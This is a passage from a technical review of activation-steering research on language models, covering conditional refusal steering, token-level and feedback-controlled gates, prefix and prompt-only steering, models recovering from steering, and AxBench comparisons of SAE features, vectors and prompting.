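A simpler rule keeps the strength constant and opens the gate only when a condition holds. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, wanted a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, which is where clamping a refusal feature failed in Phi-3 Mini. They use two vectors. The behaviour vector makes the model refuse, and the condition vector $c$ determines when to add it. They extract $c$ from the activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and open the gate according to the cosine similarity between an activation $h$ and its own projection onto $c$. This simplifies to

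$$\frac{|h\cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|} .$$

In practice they also pass the projection through a function that limits large values. Either way, the similarity is the same for $h$ and $-h$, so it cannot distinguish an activation that points along the condition vector from its opposite. The researchers search for the layer, the threshold, and whether the gate should open above or below that threshold, choosing the combination that best separates the training prompts. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, the gate opens when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048. A high similarity therefore does not mean that a request is harmful, because its meaning depends on how the classifier was tuned.

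The method improved the separation between harmful and harmless requests in all seven models they tested. These are the refusal rates for three of them:

| | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, conditional steering | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

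Adding the same refusal vector without a condition made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, so the gate accounts for the difference. The test was fairly easy, though, because the harmless requests were everyday instructions from a general data set and looked quite unlike the harmful ones. A gate might misclassify some of the disguised requests in WildGuard.

Lee and colleagues also combined conditions to make models refuse requests that involved hate speech or legal advice, and reversed a condition to make a model refuse everything except health questions. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was clearly distinct from the others.

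This kind of steering makes only one decision per answer. Once the condition holds, it applies the refusal vector at every later step. This works well for refusal, because the right response depends mostly on the request, but less well for toxicity, because an answer can turn toxic partway through and then recover.

### Choosing features at each token

The gate that Goyal and colleagues used against toxicity decides afresh at every token, and separately for each SAE feature. At token $t$, the activation becomes

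$$h'_t = h_t - \sum_f g_{t,f}\,a_f\,d_f ,$$

where $g_{t,f}$ is 1 if the encoder reading of feature $f$ is above its threshold, and 0 otherwise. The researchers selected between three and eight toxicity features per layer. One token might trigger a feature for profanity, the next a feature for insults and the one after that neither. The direction of the edit therefore changes from token to token, although it is always a combination of the same few decoder vectors. With eight features, there are 256 possible combinations, including no edit.

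The steering strength is set to between 0.5 and 2.5 times the feature's highest recorded activation, regardless of how active the feature is at a given token. The threshold for steering is a tenth of that highest activation, so at a token that barely passes it, even the weakest setting subtracts five times the feature's current activation. Clamping the feature to zero, which subtracts only the current activation, lowered the toxicity score (on a scale of 0 to 1) by about 0.14 in GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma 2 2B.

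Goyal and colleagues compared this token-level gate with constant steering and with a gate that steers the whole text if any token in it triggers a feature. In GPT-2 Small, constant steering reduced toxicity most, followed by the text-level gate and then the token-level gate. The order was the same in Gemma, except at layer 20, where the token-level gate reduced toxicity most. Strong constant steering made almost every GPT-2 Small continuation incoherent, while both gates left more of them at least partly coherent. No method changed Gemma's fluency much.

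These results do not isolate the effect of timing, because the three methods also used different features. Constant steering used the single feature that worked best, the text-level gate used the most active one, and the token-level gate used every feature that passed its threshold. The features that trigger a gate also limit how well it works. Goyal and colleagues found that feature splitting in a larger SAE made steering less effective.

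A trigger can also come too late. A feature for insults may become active only after the model has written the insult, which then stays in the text and the key-value cache. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Gan and colleagues that addresses this by backtracking. The method uses the model's internal states during generation to determine whether and how strongly to steer. If steering is needed, it discards the latest tokens and the model generates replacements with steering. This takes extra computation, but the discarded tokens no longer influence what follows.

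### A fixed budget of steered tokens

Gates that open at different rates are hard to compare, because one that steers 80% of the tokens will usually have a larger effect than one that steers 20%, regardless of which tokens they are. Eshraghi and colleagues therefore give every gate the same budget, the share of tokens it may steer. They also fix the direction $v$ and the strength $a$, so that only the gate $g_t$ differs.

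The method finds $v$ by comparing SAE feature activations on texts that show the behaviour with those on neutral texts, taking the ten features with the largest increase, adding up their decoder vectors and scaling the sum to length one. For toxicity, $a$ is negative. The SAE does not run during generation. The direction stays fixed, and only the timing of the steering adapts.

The control in this comparison is a random gate from *A Coin Flip Per Token*, an earlier paper by Eshraghi and colleagues. It steers each token with a probability equal to the budget, regardless of the text. Since any benefit from the random gate comes from steering fewer tokens, any further benefit from a better gate comes from its choice of tokens.

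Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP) is the simpler of their two new gates. It measures how well the current activation matches the target by taking its dot product with $v$, reversing the sign when the aim is suppression. If the result is below a threshold, it steers the token. The researchers tune the threshold on separate texts until the gate opens at the required rate. They keep steering on during tuning because each edit changes the activations that the gate measures next.

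CFP has no memory. It treats one gloomy word in a cheerful paragraph the same way as the fifth gloomy word in a row. The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent tokens into account. It first standardises the dot product, so that the result $\hat s_t$ is 0 for average alignment and 1 for one standard deviation above average. It then compares $\hat s_t$ with a target level $s^*$:

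$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta\, e_t .$$

The error $e_t$ is positive when the current token falls short of the target. The running average $\bar e_t$ starts at zero and gradually forgets old errors. CLABS steers the token with probability

$$p_t = p_0 + \kappa_P\, e_t + \kappa_I\,\bar e_t ,$$

and any value below 0 or above 1 is set to that limit. This is a PID controller without the derivative term. The researchers use $s^*=0.75$, $\kappa_P=1$, $\kappa_I=0.2$ and $\beta=0.2$, and adjust $p_0$ to meet the budget.

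Suppose $p_0=0.5$, the target is a cheerful hotel review, and the model is processing "The damp dark room charmed". With invented readings, the gate might behave as follows:

| Token | $\hat s_t$ | $e_t$ | $\bar e_t$ | Probability | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 71% | Steer |
| damp | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 100% | Steer |
| dark | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 94% | Steer |
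| room | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 74% | Leave |
| charmed | 1.05 | −0.30 | 0.09 | 22% | Leave |

"The" and "room" have the same reading, so CFP would treat them alike. CLABS is more likely to steer "room", but only by three percentage points, because the two tokens before it fell short of the target. With these settings, an error that persists raises the probability by up to 1.2 times its size, while an error that switches sign at every token has an effect of about 1.02 times its size. Memory therefore adds at most about 17%, and the gate responds mainly to the current token, as CFP does.

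### When the feedback is stable

A gate that reads the activations it has helped to change could overreact. It might push too hard, stop, fall behind and push too hard again. Eshraghi and colleagues derive a condition that rules this out, on the assumption that alignment responds to steering in a linear way:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \phi\,\hat s_t + (1-\phi)\,b + r\,g_t + \eta_t .$$

Here $\phi$ is the share of the current alignment that carries over to the next token, $b$ is the level at which alignment settles without steering, $r$ is how much steering one token raises the alignment of the next, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The loop is stable if

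$$0 \le \phi - r\kappa_P < 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0 \le r\kappa_I < \frac{(2-\beta)\,(1+\phi-r\kappa_P)}{\beta} .$$

With the settings above, the first condition implies the second and reduces to $r\le\phi$. Steering one token must not raise the next token's alignment, in standard deviations, by more than the share that carries over anyway. With $\phi=0.6$, a response of 0.4 meets this condition. A response of 0.8 doesn't, but the loop would still be stable, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

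When the condition holds, the average error settles at

$$e_{\infty} = \frac{(1-\phi)(s^*-b) - r\,p_0}{1-\phi+r(\kappa_P+\kappa_I)} .$$

The integral term increases the denominator, which reduces the remaining error. With $\phi=0.6$ and $r=0.4$, the denominator rises from 0.80 to 0.88 and the error falls by 9%. An integral term with no decay would remove the error completely. Eshraghi and colleagues note that the formula does not predict which gate will do best, because it holds for a fixed $p_0$ and they readjust $p_0$ for every setting in their experiments.

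The derivation also assumes that $p_t$ never needs to be clipped to stay between 0 and 1, but with these settings it often does. Since $\kappa_P=1$, $p_t$ avoids clipping only when the error falls within a range about one standard deviation wide. If the readings are normally distributed and vary as much during generation as they did on the calibration texts, at most about 38% of tokens fall within any range of that width. At the rest, CLABS steers with probability 0 or 1, as a threshold would. The proof therefore describes a controller that responds more gradually than the one in the experiments.

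### Tests on Gemma and Llama

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered at layer 16, away from toxicity or towards fear or sadness, and measured the change with classifiers. Besides the random gate, they included gates that open where the model is uncertain about the next token, and one that opens where the SAE reconstructs the activation well. Each gate steered a share of tokens within four percentage points of the budget.

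CFP and CLABS had the largest effect in all six combinations of model and target. With the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times that of the random and uncertainty gates. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89 to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering about half of them. Steering every token also tended to change the subject. In one example, the prompt was the start of a sentence about a basketball player and the target was sadness. The model wrote about being lonely when every token was steered, but with CLABS it stayed on the subject and wrote about missed games.

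To measure the damage, the researchers gave Gemma 200 ordinary instructions and applied the direction against toxicity. The table shows the results when each gate steered half of the tokens. Diversity measures how rarely the text repeats pairs of words. The last two columns show how often a judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one.

| | Perplexity | Diversity | Preferred by GPT-5 mini | Preferred by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
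|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Every token | 41.2 | 0.68 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Random gate | 30.2 | 0.81 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Uncertain tokens | 28.1 | 0.84 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Well-reconstructed tokens | 27.0 | 0.85 | 53.4% | 54.7% |
| CFP | 24.5 | 0.89 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| CLABS | 23.9 | 0.90 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

Steering every token raised perplexity by 18.2. The random gate avoided 60% of that increase just by steering half as often, and CLABS avoided 95%. Most of the fluency benefit comes from steering less, but the choice of tokens accounts for a good part of it.

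The 89 to 92% figure and the perplexity of 23.9 come from different experiments, one on emotions and one on toxicity. Steering towards an emotion did more harm. When CLABS steered Gemma towards fear at half of the tokens, perplexity was 25.4, compared with 48.6 for steering every token. However, the judges preferred CLABS's answers to the unsteered ones only 44.6% and 46.2% of the time. An answer that dwells on fear can be fluent but less helpful.

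The advantage of CLABS over a gate without memory is small. In a separate toxicity test with half of the tokens steered, a gate with a constant probability reduced the toxicity score by 0.12. The reduction grew to 0.21 when the gate responded to the current error, and to 0.24 when it also used the running average. That last gain of 0.03 is only slightly larger than the variation between runs, which was 0.02 for each version. CLABS was strongest with small budgets. With larger ones, Eshraghi and colleagues consider CFP a simpler and competitive choice. Both gates add almost no computation, since CFP needs one dot product per token and CLABS adds a few operations on single numbers.

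Methods with the same budget of edits can also steer by different amounts, because the researchers limit the activation's component along $v$ to between 0 and 40 after each edit. A token that already matches the target may hit this limit and move less than a token far from the target, which moves by the full strength. CFP and CLABS choose tokens far from the target, so they can move the activations further in total with the same number of edits. This may explain part of their larger effect on behaviour. It also makes their low perplexity more impressive, since the text stays fluent despite the larger edits.

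The experiments did not test an important alternative, steering every token more weakly. Eshraghi and colleagues chose the largest strength that kept the calibration texts fluent and used it for every gate. In the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, halving an already weak push at every token would halve the effect and cut the loss to a quarter. Steering a random half of the tokens at full strength would also halve the effect but would only halve the loss. By this estimate, the random gate is a weak baseline, and a well-timed gate's success can be credited to timing only if the gate also outperforms weaker steering at every token.

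## Whether steering must continue after the first tokens

With the gates above, steering can occur at any token until the answer ends. A simpler schedule steers just the first token or first few tokens, which works only if the effect continues after steering stops.

### How an early edit can last

An early edit can affect later tokens through the key-value cache or by changing the text they follow. Suppose someone steers a hotel review towards cheerfulness only at the last token of the prompt. If the review then opens with "What a lovely stay", the text alone may keep the rest cheerful. If it opens with "The room", as it would have without steering, any change in the words that follow must come through the cache. Huang and Liu's single-neuron experiment showed, for one prompt only, that the cache can carry an effect while the text stays the same.

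The key-value cache can hold traces of an edit from many layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a test that adds a vector at one layer and subtracts it at a later one. In all fourteen cases, from one Qwen and one Llama model, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late in the network, at layers 22 to 24 in Qwen or 18 to 25 in Llama. The effect therefore depended on the vector staying in the residual stream until those late layers. Each layer in between computes its keys and values from a stream that still contains the vector. The test did not measure whether the effect lasts across later tokens.

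### When editing one token matches adding another

A prompt also acts only through the initial context, yet it can shape a whole answer. Zhu and Zhu worked out when an edit to an existing token has the same effect on attention as an extra token in the prompt. In one attention head, let $q$ be the current token's query, and let $k_j$ and $v_j$ be the key and value of token $j$. The head's output is

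$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

where $d_k$ is the number of dimensions of a key. Let $t$ be the last token of the prompt and $p$ a token that someone could append to it. Editing $t$ gives the same output as appending $p$ if the edited token has the combined weight of both tokens and the weighted average of their values:

$$a'_t = a_t + a_p, \qquad v'_t = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

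As an example, treat values as single numbers. Suppose $t$ has weight 1 and value 2, and $p$ would have weight 3 and value 6. The edited token must then have weight 4 and value 5. If the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1, the output is 3 with either the edit or the extra token, and 1.2 with neither.

One vector has to produce both changes. Let $W_K$ and $W_V$ be the matrices that turn an activation into a key and a value. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable vector exists if there is a direction $z$ with

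$$W_V z = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad q\cdot W_K z \neq 0 .$$

Moving the activation along $z$ changes how much attention the token gets but leaves its value alone. The edit is then

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}\,(h_p-h_t) + c\,z .$$

The first term sets the value, and the number $c$ adjusts the weight. The condition is usually easy to meet. If activations have 4,096 dimensions and values have 128, $W_V$ maps at least 3,968 dimensions to zero, and only one direction among them has to affect the attention score.

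The proof assumes that the current token's activation and the original activations of the context stay fixed, whether one edits $t$ or appends $p$. It covers only one head in one layer and leaves out normalisation and positional encoding. In a running model, both interventions change what the higher layers compute, so the theorem does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent across the whole model.

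Even within one layer, each later token has its own query. The match still holds if the change in the query is at right angles to two vectors: the difference between the keys of $p$ and $t$, and the change that steering makes to the key of $t$. A 128-dimensional query can therefore change in at least 126 dimensions without affecting the match. In the remaining dimensions, the error grows at most in proportion to the size of the change. A longer instruction is harder to imitate. With ten extra tokens, the proof guarantees only 117 harmless dimensions. Steering more tokens with the same vector can also add constraints.

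The heads in a layer also share a single edit. Zhu and Zhu construct a case with two heads where a separate edit would work for each, but no single edit works for both.

They checked these predictions in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's actual attention, including normalisation and positions. The error was very small at the matched query and grew as the query moved away from it in the sensitive dimensions. The error also tended to grow with the number of extra or steered tokens.

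The matching vector depends on the prompt, context and query, so Zhu and Zhu used ordinary difference-in-means vectors to steer behaviour. They call the two kinds of vector highly correlated in the main text but claim only partial alignment in the appendix. The theorem makes it plausible that a short edit could act like a prompt, but the behavioural results have to be judged on the experimental evidence alone.

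### Trading positions for strength

If fewer tokens carry the edit, each presumably needs a stronger one. Suppose full steering adds a vector at strength $\lambda$ to every token in a set $S$. Zhu and Zhu's rule for getting nearly the same attention output by editing only token $j$ is

$$\beta = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}.$$

For example, suppose three steered tokens receive 10%, 30% and 20% of a head's attention, and other tokens receive the rest. Adding a vector at strength 1 to all three changes the output by 0.6 times the vector's value. Editing one token has to supply the same amount:

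| Token edited | Share of attention | Strength needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 6 |
| Second | 30% | 2 |
| Third | 20% | 3 |

The rule is exact if the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged. Otherwise, the bound on its error is proportional to how much the vector changes a token's attention score, and also grows with the strengths. The rule is therefore safer for the second token than for the first. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared editing one token with steering 128 tokens at strength 0.1. The strength the rule predicted for the single token gave the smallest average error of those they tried.

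$\beta$ is not necessarily the best strength for steering. The early edit stays fixed, but the strength needed to match full steering keeps changing, because full steering adds another edited token at each decoding step and attention shifts as the text grows. Matching full steering closely could also reproduce the damage it does.

### Prefix Steering in four models

Zhu and Zhu's Prefix Steering is a short edit that starts at the last prompt token. They compared spans of one and five tokens with full steering and prompting in Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. They applied each schedule both by adding a vector and by rotating the activation with COAST.

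The models had to refuse harmful requests in one task, respond positively to negative texts in another, and respond politely to impolite texts in a third. For these three tasks, MMLU-Pro measured the loss of general ability. The other two tasks used MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and required the answer on the last line, either in a LaTeX box or in plain text. For these two, the accuracy of the answers measured the loss.

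Steering only the first one or five tokens often retained much of full steering's control and preserved more of the model's ability. For each model, task and type of edit, the researchers used 50 examples to choose the layer and strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's ability. In OLMo 3 7B, steering more tokens made the model refuse harmful requests somewhat more often but reduced its accuracy on MMLU-Pro more. A stronger edit partly made up for steering fewer tokens.

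Full steering gave more control in some cases. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave better control over refusal and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, which makes it easier to prompt for a box than for plain text.

Two choices in the experiment may have favoured short prefixes. The vectors for refusal, sentiment and politeness came from activations at the last prompt token, where Prefix Steering starts, but full steering also applied them to generated tokens. The experiment also tested only four strengths for adding a vector, 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average activation length, so it would have missed any narrow range between them where full steering worked.

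*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering can produce repetitions such as "Since Since Since", and proposes a strength that starts high and then declines. Zhu and Zhu also tested fading and adaptive strengths in OLMo 3 7B, using linear and exponential decay, Dynamic Activation Composition and a method called ACT, which steers more strongly when a probe detects less of the target concept. Several of these achieved more control than steering only a short prefix, but none consistently improved both control and ability.

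This comparison does not rule out better schedules. The exponential decay was slow, with the strength still at 96% of its starting value after five tokens and 37% after 128, so the result provides little evidence about an edit that fades within a sentence. The adaptive methods used strength settings from their original papers, which may not suit OLMo.

The answer formats give the clearest evidence that an early edit can have a lasting effect. The model had up to 4,096 tokens to solve a problem, and the required line came at the end, after the reasoning, yet a short edit at the start could still change how the model wrote that line. Refusal is weaker evidence, because an opening "Sorry" may be enough to determine the rest of the answer.

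Zhu and Zhu did not establish whether steering affected the format through the cache or through the text. The steered model might have written its reasoning in a style that leads to a particular ending. One could test this by keeping the steered text, recomputing the cache without the edit just before the final line, and checking whether the format changes.

### Vectors trained for the prompt alone

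Zhu and Zhu took existing vectors and shortened the time they were active. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, instead trained vectors to edit a few prompt tokens. Their best version edits the first two and last two. Training adjusts the strength together with the direction, so the strength doesn't have to be tuned afterward for each vector.

In a small test on Gemma 2 9B, editing two, four or eight tokens, divided between the start and end of the prompt, gave similar AxBench scores of 0.91, 0.92 and 0.89. Editing every prompt token put more of the concept into the answers, raising the concept rating from 1.14 with four tokens to 1.41. But the overall score fell to 0.71 because the answers got worse in other respects.

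The larger comparison included both prompt-only and full-sequence vectors trained in this way. The table shows the results for vectors trained to make answers that contain the concept more likely than neutral answers. Steering scores run from 0 to 2, and a dash means that no score was reported for that combination. In the second test, each prompt included an instruction to avoid the concept.

| | Every token | Every token at half strength | Four prompt tokens |
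|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | | |
| Steering, ordinary prompts | 0.89 | – | 0.91 |
| Steering, prompts against the concept | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Steering, long math prompts | 0.75 | – | 0.58 |
| Math accuracy | 4.2% | 59.1% | 66.8% |
| **Qwen2.5 32B** | | | |
| Steering, ordinary prompts | 0.98 | – | 1.10 |
| Steering, prompts against the concept | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| Steering, long math prompts | 0.90 | – | 1.08 |
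| Math accuracy | 6.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

Without steering, the models solved 93% and 97% of the math problems. Steering every token at full strength destroyed nearly all of this ability, but halving the strength restored most of it. The low accuracy at full strength is therefore not enough on its own to show that steering must stop after the prompt. The methods can be compared more fairly on the prompts against the concept, where full-sequence steering at half strength was hardly effective. The prompt-only vectors kept much of their effect on these prompts, with slightly higher math accuracy.

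The method is weaker on the long math prompts, which contain five worked examples and average about 1,000 tokens, of which it edits only four. In Gemma 2 9B, the rating for the presence of the concept was 0.61, against 1.35 with full-sequence steering. In Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.36 against 1.42. The gap was smaller in Qwen, at 1.02 against 1.28, and its prompt-only answers scored higher overall because they followed the instructions better. Larger models may therefore need less continued steering, but Qwen differs from the Gemma models in more than size.

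Attention patterns may explain why steering every token did so much harm. Bao and colleagues examined these patterns in Gemma 2 2B for one concept and one instruction, "How can I make a cake?" With full-sequence steering, tokens attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, and three of the eight heads in the layer almost stopped attending to the instruction. The prompt-only vector left the pattern close to normal. Attending less to the question would plausibly make a model worse at multi-step problems, but a single example cannot establish that this caused the harm.

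Bao and colleagues say that one cannot simply apply a full-sequence vector to the prompt alone, partly because the two kinds of vector point in different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.25. But different directions can produce the same behaviour, and Zhu and Zhu's difference-in-means vectors did work at a single token. Zhu and Zhu's tasks may also have been easier than those in AxBench, which tests hundreds of specific concepts, many of them unrelated to the instruction.

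Another approach acts on attention directly. Zhu and Zhu cite a method by Kang and colleagues that follows a prompt's contributions to attention. This would address the mechanism in Zhu and Zhu's theorem without going through a token's activation.

### Models that recover during steering

Models sometimes return to the original task while steering is still on, contrary to the assumption so far that an effect tends to continue once started. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain things such as how to calculate a probability, while adding the decoder vector of an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. In one example, a feature for body positions made Llama 3.3 70B begin by discussing standing, sitting and lying. The model then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability,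 though it still brought in Snell's law from optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted its answer in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8% of all steered responses. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved on a first attempt in less than 1%. No model restarted its answer in 7,892 responses without steering. Vectors computed from Wikipedia texts gave a similar improvement rate of 3.6% in the 70B model, so the effect is not specific to SAE features.

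Recovery was most common at intermediate strengths. With stronger steering, the text broke down into repetition. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised the share of answers it restarted from 7.4% to 31.7%. A prompt can therefore work against a vector that is active at every token.

To see what triggered the restarts, McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the openings of steered answers. It corrected itself in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% in a matched test with steering on. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The off-topic text was enough to trigger a correction, and continued steering made corrections rarer and less successful.

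A brief edit that sends the answer off topic leaves the model in much the same position as in that test. The model continues from off-topic text without further steering, although the cache still contains the edited entries. The off-topic text can then lead the model back to the topic instead of preserving the edit's effect. The test's rates do not apply directly to brief edits, because its openings came from answers in which the steered model had already corrected itself.

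Recent on-topic text also helps a model stay on topic after a correction. McKenzie and colleagues scored steered continuations for relevance in 447 cases. The average was 8.7 when the model started the answer from scratch, 30.4 when it continued from an on-topic opening written without steering, and 54.5 for the text that originally followed the correction. They conclude that recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement. Selection may explain some of the rest. If these cases counted as recoveries because the final attempt was better, the original endings would score well because of how the cases were chosen, and the new continuations would not have this advantage.

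Some of the resistance may come from particular features. Clamping to zero 26 features whose activity differed between on-topic and off-topic answers reduced the share of restarted answers from 7.4% to 5.5%. Clamping random features did not reduce recovery. The researchers do not claim to have found a mechanism for monitoring errors, because the 26 features are a mixed group and some of their labels fit that role poorly.

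The measured rates cover only explicit restarts. A model could also drift back to the question over several sentences without explicitly restarting. McKenzie and colleagues tried a broader judge for such cases but dropped it because its ratings were far higher than people's.

### Long answers

A brief edit seems most promising when the first words determine the behaviour, as with refusal, or when nothing in the context opposes it. It is riskier when the behaviour conflicts with the question or when a long prompt competes with a few edited tokens. There is little evidence on long answers. Zhu and Zhu limited answers to 512 tokens in the refusal, sentiment and politeness tests, and Bao and colleagues used 128 in their main steering test. Only the answer-format tests required an effect to last through long reasoning, and they required it only at the end.

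A compromise is to repeat the edit at intervals. *VERS* (2026) reports steering a reasoning model away from expressions of doubt by adding a vector at paragraph breaks, about 36 times in one answer. Only about 1% of the tokens came right after a steered break. Steering reduced the share of sixth to tenth paragraphs that began with doubt from 41.8% to 0.4%, and the effect did not fade later in the answer. Random vectors of the same length at the same places did not have this effect, so it came from the vector's direction rather than from the repeated disturbance. The test did not include a single edit at the start, so it does not show how many of the 36 edits were necessary.

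## Head-to-head tests of features, fixed vectors and prompting

AxBench, which Wu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, tests steering, prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts with the same ratings. Prompting worked best, and SAE features did much worse. Jørgensen and Hansen replied that better-chosen features steer much better. Jiaqing Xie found in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* that features can beat a difference-in-means vector on mathematics if the steering fades after the first few tokens.

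### How AxBench scores an answer

The concepts in AxBench are labels of SAE features. Wu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, where language models had written most of the labels. They drew 500 concepts for each of four settings: layers 10 and 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of the 9B version. Two examples are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

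For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that contain it, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary responses. Methods that need labelled data learn from these 144 examples. SAE steering doesn't need them because each concept is already paired with a feature. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt that tells Gemma to refer to the concept even where it seems out of place. This prompt goes before the user's instruction.

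The steering test uses ten instructions per concept from AlpacaEval, a public set of user requests, and answers of up to 128 tokens. All the steering vectors are static, so AxBench compares directions and not timing. GPT-4o mini gives the three ratings from 0 to 2 described earlier, for the concept ($c$), relevance ($r$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score is their harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}.$$

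As any rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and $S$ falls to zero. The effect is visible in three answers that Jørgensen and Hansen produced by clamping features in Gemma 2 9B:

| Feature | What the model wrote | $c$ | $r$ | $f$ | Ordinary mean | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | The French for "good evening", then advice to drink responsibly | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
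| Formula 1 | Song lyrics about pole position | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | A guide to Beijing, when asked about Montgomery, Alabama | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two answers have the same arithmetic mean, but the guide to Beijing scores zero because it ignores the question. A method therefore can't score well just by repeating the name of the concept.

With these ratings, an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2, so if the average score is $s$, the share of answers that score above zero is between $s/2$ and $s$. An average of 0.165, for example, means that at least 83% of the answers were rated 0 on at least one measure.

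### The AxBench results

The table gives the main methods' average scores for steering and concept detection, then their steering scores in each setting. The detection score is the probability that a method assigns a higher reading to a random text with the concept than to one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. LoReFT fine-tunes a model by training small edits to its activations.

| Method | Average steering | Average detection | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
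|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature chosen from labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
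| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Prompting does much better than every method that adds a vector, except in the smaller model, where ReFT-r1 comes close at layer 10. In one example, Wu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. The prompted model compared nature to a sculptor and explained how beak shapes spread through a population of birds. The model steered with an SAE feature described natural selection as if it were a conference, calling it "a resounding success" and praising the enthusiasm of the participants.

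The gap between difference-in-means vectors and SAE features depends on the layer. Counting ties as half, the difference-in-means vector scored higher on 63% of concepts at layer 10 of the smaller model and on 52% at layer 31 of the larger one.

Better detection did not lead to better steering. Using the labelled examples to pick the feature that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Linear probes detected concepts almost perfectly but steered worse than the SAE features. Detection was also a fairly easy test, since a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

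Difference-in-means vectors may have been at a disadvantage. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the mean difference includes any difference in style between the two models. The positive examples for a programming concept also answer programming requests, while about 70% of the negative ones answer ordinary text requests, so the vector for a particular programming error also steers towards code in general. Matched pairs, such as those of Panickssery and colleagues, would cancel much of these differences.

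Labelled examples are also cheap. A full set of 144 cost less than one cent per concept, so an SAE saves little money when the user already knows which concept to steer towards. Wu and colleagues also trained a model to produce a ReFT-r1 vector directly from a written description. For concepts the model had not seen in training, these vectors scored 0.466 at layer 20 of the larger model, compared with 0.630 for vectors trained on examples and less than half of 0.466 for the SAE features.

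### Features chosen from Stack Exchange tags

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAE result. Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore replaced them with tags that people had put on their own posts in eleven Stack Exchange forums, which cover subjects such as sports, cooking and law. A question about baseball might have the tags "baseball" and "mlb".

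For every post, they compute the share of tokens at which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, they count this as a prediction that the post has the tag. Let $TP$ be the number of correct predictions, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of tagged posts that the feature misses. The usual measure of agreement, the F1 score, is $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$. It depends on how common the tag is, so scores for different tags aren't comparable. The calibrated version corrects for this by weighting the false alarms:

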